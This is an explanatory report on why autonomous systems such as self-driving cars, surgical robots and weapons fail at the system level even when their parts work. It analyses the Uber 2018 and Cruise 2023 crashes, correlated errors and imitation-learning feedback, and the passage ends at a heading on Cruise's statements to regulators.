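# System-Level Failures in Self-Driving Cars, Robotic Surgery and Autonomous Weapons

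## What is the difference between a component error and a system-level failure?

Self-driving cars, surgical robots and autonomous weapons do all or part of tasks that trained people used to do by hand. Each depends on sensors, software, and motors or munitions, as well as the people who supervise the machine and the organisation that runs it. A component error occurs when one of these parts departs from its own specification, such as when a camera stops working or an object classifier (software that labels what the sensors pick up) labels a pedestrian as a bicycle. A system-level failure occurs when the deployed system, made up of machines, people, procedures and surroundings, causes or risks harm, whether or not any part departed from its specification.

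The distinction comes from safety engineering, and its standard examples come from aviation and spaceflight, where the software followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Engineers can respond to a component error by repairing the part or adding a spare, but neither helps much with a system-level failure where every part worked as designed.

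### Reliability and safety

A component is a part that engineers can specify and test alone, such as a camera or a braking controller. Much of the vocabulary here comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her *Safety-III* defines an engineered system as a combination of components, including people, that someone has created to perform a useful function together. By that definition, a hospital's whole robotic surgery programme is a system, and the robot is one part of it. The environment is anything outside the system that affects it and that its designers control only partly or not at all, such as weather, other drivers or a patient's anatomy.

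*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) defines an accident as an undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss. A hazard is a system state that will lead to an accident if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. A car that enters a junction while unable to detect cross traffic is in a hazardous state even if the road is empty.

Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from accidents or, in Leveson's later wording, freedom from losses that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable. The later wording is useful for weapons. A missile is meant to destroy, so someone has to say which losses count as accidents.

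A system can be reliable but unsafe, or safe but unreliable. A chemical plant that consistently meets its production quota while leaking poison into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe. Leveson gives the example of a gun, which is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but safe to fire only in the desert. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, make the same point with a humanoid robot that might work in a factory or a retirement home, where the hazards would differ even if the hardware were identical.

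Conversely, a machine that shuts down into a harmless state whenever a part fails may be very unreliable but quite safe. Similarly, operators who ignore a written procedure count as unreliable, yet they have sometimes prevented an accident by doing so because the procedure was wrong for the circumstances. According to Leveson, following the instructions from training contributed to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

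Reliability and safety can conflict, so improving one can worsen the other. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage greater. A driverless taxi that stops at every unfamiliar object provides poor service. Stopping keeps it safe on a quiet street but is dangerous on a railway crossing.

### Leveson's two kinds of accident

In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail, perhaps in a cascade. Engineers usually treat such failures as random events and estimate how often they will occur. In a component interaction accident, the harm arises from the way parts affect one another, even if none of them has failed. Leveson counts people and organisations among those parts, along with hardware and software. A "failure" here means that a part did not do what its requirements specify, so it is a component error in the sense given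 above. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance.

Her main example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Sensors in its legs were meant to detect touchdown, when the software had to cut the descent engines. Unfolding the legs during the descent also caused the sensors to send brief false signals. This was normal, and mechanical engineers expected it. As its requirements specified, the software treated the signals as a landing and switched off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a method for analysing hazards in whole systems, adds that the programmers had started the software early to even out the load on the processor. Under the original plan, the software would not yet have been running when the false signals occurred, so they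 would have had no effect.

A landing in Warsaw in 1993 followed the same pattern, with people on board. Reverse thrust helps an aircraft stop on the ground but is dangerous in the air, so the Airbus A320's software blocked it until the aircraft had landed. *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2018) explains that the software registered a landing only when each main landing-gear strut carried at least 6.3 tons and the wheels were turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft came down in a crosswind, one side first, on a runway so wet that the wheels slid on the water. Reverse thrust came nine seconds after touchdown, too late to prevent a crash that killed two people. No part had broken, so Airbus changed the requirement, lowering the load threshold to 2 tons.

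Somebody still made a mistake in these cases, by writing a faulty requirement or leaving one out, and Leveson calls the result a system design error. Her categories also depend on what the specification includes. If the lander's software requirements had mentioned the false signals, the same code would have violated them, and the same crash would have been a component failure accident. The distinction is still useful for deciding where to investigate, because testing each part against its own requirements could not have exposed the problem. Leveson treats such accidents as preventable, unlike the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in his older theory of "normal accidents" that some technologies make them inevitable.

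### The Boeing 787 battery

Accidents often involve both a component error and a system-level failure. On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the rear cabin of a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked at a gate in Boston. A lithium-ion battery was burning in an equipment bay below. The passengers and crew had already left, and the only person hurt was a firefighter, who had minor injuries.

Leveson uses the incident as a teaching example in the lecture slides *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*. In this version, one unit monitored the battery bay for smoke and used fans and ducts to blow it overboard. Another unit shut down various electronics, including the ventilation, when battery voltage fell. When the battery burned, its voltage fell and the ventilation stopped, so nothing could direct the smoke away from the cabin. The software met every requirement, but the requirements were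 unsafe in combination.

The official investigation by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes a somewhat different mechanism. The aircraft's only source of electricity at the time was the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail, whose controller drew its own power from the battery. The battery failed at 10:21:15, the engine shut down 22 seconds later, and the valves that should have steered the smoke outside lost power. The smoke-removal system thus depended, through the auxiliary power unit and its controller, on the battery whose smoke it had to remove. This explanation doesn't require any unit to have switched off the ventilation because of low voltage. The NTSB's account deserves more weight on the details than a slide, but the interaction appears in both.

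The accident in this example began with a component failure. One battery cell short-circuited internally, overheated and set off the other seven. Leveson and Thomas include the accident in a group of cases whose problems, they write, did not stem from individual component failures, but that claim is too strong for this case. Boeing had estimated that a cell would vent (release hot gas and fluid) about once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries vented within nine days, in a fleet that had flown fewer than 52,000 hours.

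But the wrong estimate itself had a system-level cause. In 2006 the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a nail through one cell to cause a short circuit. The cell smoked and its neighbours grew warmer, but the overheating did not spread. Boeing concluded, partly from this test, that the worst outcome was some smoke, which the aircraft's ventilation could handle. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) pointed out that GS Yuasa had tested the battery by itself, without its electrical and mechanical connections to the aircraft. When the NTSB repeated the nail test with a ground wire like the aircraft's, a heavy current ran through the wire and arcing welded the cell to the battery case. In another test, at the battery's maximum operating temperature, the overheating spread to every cell. The assumption about ventilation was also wrong, for the reason already given. Boeing's redesign addressed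 both levels by adding insulation between the cells and enclosing the battery in steel, with a duct leading out of the aircraft.

### From sensor to harm

Self-driving cars, surgical robots and autonomous weapons have little hardware in common, but they all follow the same steps from detecting something to acting on it. McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as a repeating cycle in which the machine senses its surroundings, interprets the readings, decides what to do, and acts. The readings and interpretations form the machine's world model, its working picture of what is around it. The cycle runs within a wider setting made up of the people who supervise the machine, the organisation that deploys it, and the environment in which it works.

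| Link | Driverless taxi | Surgical robot | Weapon system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Cameras, radar, laser ranging | Camera inside the body, position sensors in the arms | Radar, radio identification, drone and satellite images |
| Interpretation | Software labels objects and predicts their paths | Mostly the surgeon, reading the image | Software or crew classify an aircraft or a building |
| Decision | Software plans path and speed | Mostly the surgeon | Crew, commander or an automatic mode |
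| Action | Steering, braking | Arms reproduce the surgeon's hand movements | Launch or strike |
| Human supervision | Remote staff who answer the car's questions | Surgeon and operating-room team | Console crew, officers who review targets |
| Organisation | Taxi company and its software releases | Hospital, manufacturer, training | Chain of command, rules for opening fire, upkeep of target data |
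| Surroundings | Pedestrians, traffic, weather | The patient's anatomy, the room | Friendly aircraft, civilians near the target |

A misidentification is an error in interpreting sensor data. If a self-driving car's software labels a pedestrian as a bicycle, its model of the world is wrong, but an injury requires several other conditions. The planning software must treat the two labels differently, since software that brakes for anything solid in the car's path will stop for either. The car must be too fast or too close for a later correction to help. Any backup, whether an independent braking system or a person watching, must miss the problem or act too late. The company must have sent the car onto this kind of street, either unaware of the weakness or willing to accept it. And the pedestrian must be in the road. Similar conditions apply to a weapon, though the crew may have only seconds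 to question a label, and nobody can reverse an interceptor strike.

Harm can also begin when a machine decides what to do. McDermid and colleagues separately analyze decisions that would be undesirable even if the machine's world model were perfect. For example, a car can identify everything around it correctly and still choose the wrong moment to pull over. Because the cycle repeats, each action changes what the machine senses next, so a small error can correct itself within a second or grow.

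Machine learning makes the term "component error" harder to apply. The Mars lander's programmers could state in one line what a landing signal should trigger, but nobody can write out what every pedestrian looks like, so developers train a classifier on examples and specify how often it must be right. A classifier can mislabel a pedestrian and still meet that target. A system that is safe only if its classifier never errs is therefore unsafe by design, even if the classifier is very accurate.

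### How autonomous the three sectors are

Designers try to keep this manageable by limiting where a machine works. The operational design domain is the set of conditions (places, speeds, weather, tasks) in which a system is meant to function. London's Docklands Light Railway has run trains without drivers for decades with a good safety record. McDermid and colleagues point out that its domain contributes much to this, because barriers keep people off the track and signals control every movement. A city street has neither of these protections. They also consider it unrealistic to assume that a machine will always stay inside its domain, so designers have to plan for when it leaves, for instance in a sudden rainstorm.

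Cars have an agreed scale of autonomy. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. At Levels 1 and 2, the system helps with steering or speed while a person drives. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the complete driving task, though a Level 3 car may still ask a person to take over. A Level 4 car must cope unaided within its operational design domain, and Level 5 removes the limits on that domain. The levels describe how a person and the machine divide the work, but they don't measure how safely either does it.

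As of late 2026, driverless taxis are the most autonomous machines in this report that the public encounters every day. Companies such as Waymo carry paying passengers on public roads in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat, which is Level 4 automation. Remote staff can advise a car, but they don't usually drive it.

In most robotic operations, by contrast, a surgeon sits at a console and moves hand controls, and the robot's arms reproduce the movements on a smaller scale inside the patient. Some machines perform a bounded step themselves, such as milling bone to a plan the surgeon has approved. Because the surgeon does the interpreting and deciding, a misidentification is usually a human error. The machine is more likely to contribute to an accident through how it moves, what it shows the surgeon, or how the team around it works.

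Weapons vary the most in how much control they leave to people. Some air defence systems, including the American Patriot, have an automatic mode that can detect, classify and engage an incoming object unless the crew intervenes, because a missile may leave no time to wait for approval. Military decision-support systems only sort intelligence and recommend targets, and officers formally decide whether to strike. An officer therefore has to approve a strike on a misidentified building, while an air defence system in automatic mode can fire on a misidentified aircraft without approval.

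## Why can accurate parts make an unsafe whole?

Engineers usually measure accuracy one part at a time, under test conditions. Even when every accurate part stays within its specification, the whole system can be unsafe for at least four reasons. Two parts may err at the same moments. A small error may move the machine into situations its training did not cover. One part may rely on something another part never guaranteed. The surroundings may also change, so that the same error rate does more harm.

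### Errors that coincide

Engineers often protect against a fallible part by adding a second one to check it. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) gives the example of a laboratory worker who misses 20% of hazards and an AI assistant that misses 30%. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, both will miss only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of hazards.

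The calculation fails if the two tend to miss the same hazards. Let p and q be the two miss rates, and let r be the correlation between the misses, which is 0 when they are independent and rises as they coincide more often. By the definition of correlation, the share of hazards that both miss is

pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q)).

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, the square root is about 0.18. A correlation of 0.5 therefore adds about 9 percentage points to the share of hazards that both the worker and the assistant miss, raising it from 6% to about 15%. The highest correlation possible with these miss rates is about 0.76, at which the assistant misses everything the worker misses and so adds no protection.

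A shared blind spot has this effect. Suppose that poor lighting hides 12 of every 100 hazards from both the worker and the assistant. Of the other 88, the worker misses 8 and the assistant misses 18. Even if those misses are independent, one or two of the 88 will get past both, so they jointly miss about 14 hazards. A third checker with the same blind spot could catch the one or two, but the 12 would remain however many such checkers the laboratory added.

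Correlation matters even more when errors are rare. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million cases. If their failures have a correlation of only 0.1, they fail together about once in 100,000 cases, a thousand times as often.

This affects some arguments for self-driving cars. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) aims for fewer than one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours of driving. Confirming that directly would take more than a billion hours, so the paper assumes that sensors fail somewhat independently. If two sensing systems were fully independent, each could fail about once in 30,000 hours and the pair would still meet the target. The paper defends the assumption by noting that bad weather affects sensors differently. A camera may miss an object in fog, while lidar (laser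 ranging) may report one that isn't there.

That argument is reasonable for fog, but other causes affect several sensors in the same way. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and one example was the Boeing 787's battery, which powered its own smoke protection. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software that freezes or delays data before the car combines its sensor readings. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) adds that sensors with overlapping views are not independent if the car merges their data into a single picture. It recommends separate channels, each able to drive the car safely alone.

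Experiments suggest that it is hard to make machine-learning systems fail independently. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained image classifiers that differed in their training data, design and starting values. The errors of even the most diverse networks had a correlation of nearly 0.60. A special training objective could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of an object, as different sensors would, helped more but did not make their errors fully independent. The experiments used small academic datasets, so the figures may not apply to a car.

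The errors of a person and a machine are less alike than those of two machines. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared human and model judgements on tasks such as spotting unsafe actions by AI systems. The errors of people and models had a correlation of 0.41, against 0.60 for two models from different companies. With the laboratory miss rates above, a correlation of 0.41 would mean that the person and the machine miss the same hazard about 14% of the time, so a human check helps, but much less than it would if their errors were independent. Human raters also corrected fewer of a model's errors when that model assisted them.

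### Errors that feed back

Driving and surgery are sequences of actions, and each action affects the situation the machine faces next. Developers often train driving software to imitate recordings of human drivers. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that this method can fail even when the software imitates people very accurately.

Suppose the software errs with probability ε at each step in situations that human drivers reached. Over a task of T steps, it makes at most T²ε mistakes on average. It has T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability ε. That mistake may put it in a situation that no human driver reached and its training didn't cover, where it could be wrong at every remaining step, up to T steps in all. Multiplying T, ε and T gives the bound.

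For example, software that makes ten decisions per second takes 600 steps in a minute. If it errs once in 10,000 steps and each error affects only its own step, the expected number of bad steps is 0.06. The bound is 36. For a two-minute drive the figures are 0.12 and 144, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) sets out the assumptions behind this result. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, any action that differs from the expert's counts as an error, and developers measure ε only in situations that the expert reached. T²ε is a worst case that some tasks reach, but the cost grows only in proportion to T if the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps and the software is accurate in the situations its own actions lead to.

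That suggests a remedy, which Ross and colleagues called DAgger. Developers let the software act, ask the expert what to do in the situations it gets into, and add the answers to the training data. Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. Training on more laps by a human player did not reduce the falls, because the laps were very similar and rarely showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the kart no longer fell off.

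Later theory has produced both better and worse bounds. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that, with a suitable training objective, the error from imitating a consistent expert can grow in proportion to T without any such interaction, if the software can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) showed that error can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions are continuous, as in steering, where software almost never matches the expert's angle exactly. This can happen even in a system where disturbances normally die away. Sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem, and so can more complex software, such as software that commits to several actions at a time. Error therefore doesn't always grow with the square of T,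 and its growth depends mostly on whether the machine can recover and whether its training included the situations that follow a mistake.

### Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving

Open-loop testing largely hides this problem. The software receives recorded data and proposes a plan, but the plan has no effect on the data it receives next. In closed-loop testing, a simulator or a real car carries out the plan, and the software must respond to the results. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives further reasons why the two kinds of test can give different results. An open-loop test may penalise a sensible plan because the human driver did something else, and the other vehicles in a recording do not react to the car.

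Some open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving better than others. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The traditional open-loop measure is the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. Across seven systems, its correlation with the closed-loop driving score was −0.36. The correlation should be negative, since a smaller distance should go with better driving, but with only seven systems the result could easily be chance.

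A newer open-loop score, which also considers collisions, leaving the road and progress, did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. It still misranked some of them. SafeDrive ranked third in open loop but fifth in closed loop, because it drove cautiously and was penalized for being too slow. Wang and colleagues suggest that the effects of small tendencies can build up over a drive. A car that drives slightly too slowly may miss a green light, wait through the red one and eventually run out of time.

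Other studies fall between these two results. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested models that process both images and text, and found rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.66 for different open-loop skills. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the system with the worst open-loop error also did worst in closed loop, but the system with the best open-loop error did not do best. Wang and colleagues also cite Waymo work in which open-loop error tracked closed-loop failures among models of a single design. Open-loop tests need few resources and can rule out poor systems, but they're a weak basis for choosing between good ones.

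Accuracy scores can also mislead a company deciding whether to release an update. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated a trained driving planner on newly logged human driving in 12 separate runs. The updated planner's paths were closer to the recorded ones than the original's in 6 runs, but it scored worse than the original in closed-loop simulation in all 12. The researchers had trained the original planner themselves, so the study simulates a release decision rather than describing one that a company made.

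The most direct evidence of feedback comes from *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether publicly released driving models could turn at a junction. On recorded data, 86–95% of the models' plans for turns succeeded. In closed-loop simulators built from real driving logs, the models completed 36% of turns on average, even though that test applied a more lenient rule. The cars failed most often by leaving the road or hitting something beside it, and seldom because of other traffic.

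To find the cause, Gao and colleagues compared plans that one model made from the human driver's positions with plans it made from positions it had reached by itself. Inside junctions, 2–3% of the plans made from the human's positions strayed outside a 1-metre corridor around the human path, compared with 12% of those made from the model's own positions. They also disturbed the car during turns that three models normally completed. Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to the junction, in the direction each model handled worse, made the models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns. Moving the car 5 cm sideways caused a failure in only 1 of 176 runs.

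The researchers also ran the reverse experiment. When they corrected each plan for the error in the car's heading, typically by less than 2 degrees, about half of the failed turns succeeded. Corrections of the same size in a random direction made 3 of 71 failed turns succeed. Finally, they retrained a lane-keeping model that completed only 19% of the turns in one simulator. Training on recorded driving raised this to 51%, and a further stage using DAgger raised it to 76%. Human drivers had completed all of those turns. These results come from research models in simulation, not any company's robotaxis, but they support the explanation Ross and Bagnell gave in 2010.

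### Guarantees that nobody gave

A part's specification usually guarantees some property of its output only if its input meets some assumption. When engineers connect two parts, the first part's guarantees have to satisfy the second part's assumptions. Otherwise, both parts can meet their specifications and the combination can still fail. The Mars lander's engine software, for example, assumed that a signal from the legs meant touchdown, which nobody had guaranteed.

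In a self-driving car, accurate parts can fail together when the software that detects objects passes its results to the software that plans the route. *The missing link* (2021) points out that a detector works on one image at a time, but the danger often depends on a sequence of images. If the detector repeatedly misplaces an oncoming vehicle, the car may misjudge the vehicle's speed and turn left in front of it.

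An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen with no component error. A detector is specified to locate vehicles to within 1 metre. An oncoming car is 67.5 metres away, travelling at 15 metres per second, and the detector reports 66.5 metres. Half a second later the car is 60 metres away and the detector reports 61. Both readings meet the specification, but it guarantees only position, and the planner needs a guarantee about speed. The planner calculates from the readings that the car moved 5.5 metres in half a second, a speed of 11 metres per second, and will arrive in about 5.5 seconds. It will really arrive in 4. If the left turn takes 5 seconds, the planner will begin it, correctly following its own rules.

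The same mismatch can occur between a product and the evidence that it is safe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX 8 airliner and argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record on a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence of safety. The subsystem differed in important ways on the airliner, and pilots did not know about the differences. Fatal crashes followed, and the fleet was grounded for more than a year. The tanker's record did not guarantee that the subsystem would be safe on a different aircraft with different pilots.

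An operational design domain can also create a mismatch. Suppose a company shows that its car is safe in clear weather and programs it to stop operating in fog. The safety argument then depends on the car's ability to recognise fog. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that such a check will make errors of its own if it uses machine learning. The check may also perform especially badly on foggy camera images, so fog could impair both the car's vision and the check meant to stop it from driving.

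### The same error rate in new surroundings

The number of errors a part makes depends on both its error rate and how many cases it meets. Suppose a car fails to notice 1 in every 100,000 pedestrians. On a motorway where it meets one pedestrian per 1,000 hours, it misses one every 100 million hours. In a city centre where it meets 200 per hour, it misses one every 500 hours. A company that moves its cars from the motorway to the city centre makes them far more dangerous, even if the software stays the same.

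The error rate can also rise when rare cases become more common, because it is an average over different kinds of case. The National Academies explain that machine learning tends to keep this average low by doing well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. For example, a classifier that errs on 1% of common cases and 20% of rare ones has an overall error rate of 1.2% if rare cases make up 1% of the total. If they make up 20%, the rate is 4.8%, although the classifier's performance on each kind of case is unchanged.

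Hospitals often have this problem. Developers may train an imaging system on patients at a university hospital and then sell it to a hospital that treats mainly veterans or people from rural areas, where the mix of cases is very different. Similarly, in air defence, false alarms are more likely to outnumber real targets when hostile aircraft are rare.

### What an average accuracy score hides

An accuracy score counts every error equally, whether or not it could hurt anyone. Suppose a car's software takes one second too long to recognise a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, which the score counts as the same error at any speed. The car needs another half second before its brakes act, and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. It stops with more than 12 metres to spare if it was travelling at 30 km/h, but at 60 km/h it hits the pedestrian at about 52 km/h.

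Distance matters for a similar reason. Suppose one detector misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, all of them more than 80 metres away, but detects each one later, before the car needs to brake. Another misses only 50 of 10,000, but 10 of those are directly in front of the car. The second detector is more accurate, at 99.5% against 99.0%, but much more dangerous.

The timing of errors matters too. At ten images per second, a camera takes 36,000 images in an hour, and a detector that fails on 1% of them fails on 360. If those failures are scattered, each lasts a tenth of a second and software that tracks objects over time would hardly be affected, but if they happen in a row, the car goes 36 seconds without working detection.

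The harm from a wrong label also depends on the planner. If the planner predicts that bicycles will continue along the lane and pedestrians will cross it, mislabeling a pedestrian as a bicycle makes the car predict the wrong position for that person.

*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) attempts to put a number on this for motorways. The model divides driving into three speed ranges. For each, it multiplies the share of driving in that range by the chance that the traffic situation is potentially dangerous:

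(0.234 × 0.308) + (0.640 × 0.176) + (0.126 × 0.115) ≈ 0.199.

By this estimate, about 20% of severe perception errors could lead to a failure of the whole vehicle. The calculation assumes that the car is equally likely to miss an object at any speed, which the paper acknowledges may not hold because a faster car needs to see further ahead. The figure would also differ in a city. But the calculation shows that a developer cannot work out an accident rate from an error rate without information about speed and traffic, which tests of the detector alone do not provide.

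Designers can use the same reasoning to make errors less harmful without making them rarer. The National Academies use the example of a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. They recommend that the car slow down and move closer, which gives the vision system a better view and leaves more time to stop if its first estimate was wrong.

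## What went wrong in the Uber crash of 2018 and the Cruise crash of 2023?

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. Investigators found no broken sensor or computer in either car. Both cars misread what was in front of them, but their responses followed fixed rules that engineers had chosen, in some cases to make the cars safer.

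### Tempe, second by second

The best account of the Uber crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on the car's data. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) on a road with street lighting. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road from the car's left, where there was no crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away.

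| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
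| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency, holds off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans a gentle slowdown |

The wrong labels did so much damage because the software used them to predict an object's path. It based each prediction on the object's earlier positions and on a goal that depended on its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road.

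The software also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it kept labelling that person as a pedestrian, and it never labelled Herzberg as one. The prediction software therefore relied on stable labels, which the labelling software did not provide.

### Why the car did not brake

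The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required the car to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, or to increase its braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not warn the operator during that second. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently.

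After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision completely. By then hard braking could not, so the software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed somewhat since first detecting her, mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brake controller had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. These were real engineering problems, but Uber's replacement was weaker in some respects, since Volvo's system would brake to reduce the severity of a crash it could not prevent.

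### The operator, the company and the state

That left the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone. Video from inside the car shows that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and didn't look up until about 1 second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked only afterwards. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and respond in time.

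Uber banned operators from using their phones and had cameras that could show whether they obeyed. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the rule. But supervisors rarely watched the videos unless someone had reported a problem, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's videos. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, which gave her plenty of opportunity to become complacent.

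Uber had also removed the second person from its test cars in the autumn of 2017. That person's main job was to record unusual events, but they could also have noticed a hazard or a distracted colleague. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including Cruise, used two people at the time. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager.

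Arizona did little to make up for this. The state required a written safety statement only from developers testing cars with nobody inside. Uber's cars always carried an operator, so Uber filed no statement. Arizona also had no process for reviewing test plans in advance.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. This ranking gives the operator more prominence than the rest of the NTSB's analysis supports. The NTSB also concluded from earlier research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and Uber's emergency design depended on one person doing that.

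Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car now carried two people and a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and Uber left Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, in December 2020.

### San Francisco: a collision and a second movement

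Most of what the public knows about the Cruise crash comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned and released together (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's conduct, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society cautioned that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted (Stanford CIS, 2024). The timings below come from Exponent.

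At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a pedestrian entered a crosswalk on 5th Street against the signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the next one, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph. The robotaxi was beside the Nissan, travelling at 17.6 mph. Its software had labelled and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan correctly, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But the planning software checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's path. It predicted that neither would, and the robotaxi continued to accelerate.

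The Nissan carried the pedestrian for 1.7 seconds and then threw her into the robotaxi's lane, where she landed 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. The robotaxi began braking 0.25 seconds before contact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped about 1.8 seconds after first hitting her.

That stop lasted less than a tenth of a second. The software's response to a collision depended partly on which side of the car was hit, which it determined from the object's last tracked position. The pedestrian was lying on the road, and the lidar sensors used for tracking detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a milder response, in which the car moves to the outermost lane and stops.

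The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat its position as a place to stop. The car set off again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected the legs briefly but never tracked them.

The car stopped dragging the person because one rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software interpreted as a fault in the car. The software never recognised that somebody was underneath. According to Quinn Emanuel, without the apparent fault, a Cruise car could have searched for a stopping place for up to 100 feet or a full block.

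*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), by Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, points out that Cruise intended the second movement as a safety measure to reach a "minimal risk condition", which here meant stopping out of the way of traffic. Moving out of traffic is sensible after a scrape with another vehicle but dangerous when the software has not identified what the car hit. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

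It is unclear whether remote staff could have helped. Koopman writes that the staff seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. Cruise's interview notes record one remote worker who could see and hear "the bumps" and another who saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either worker. Fortune (2024) reported that the internal investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw.

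### What Cruise told its regulators

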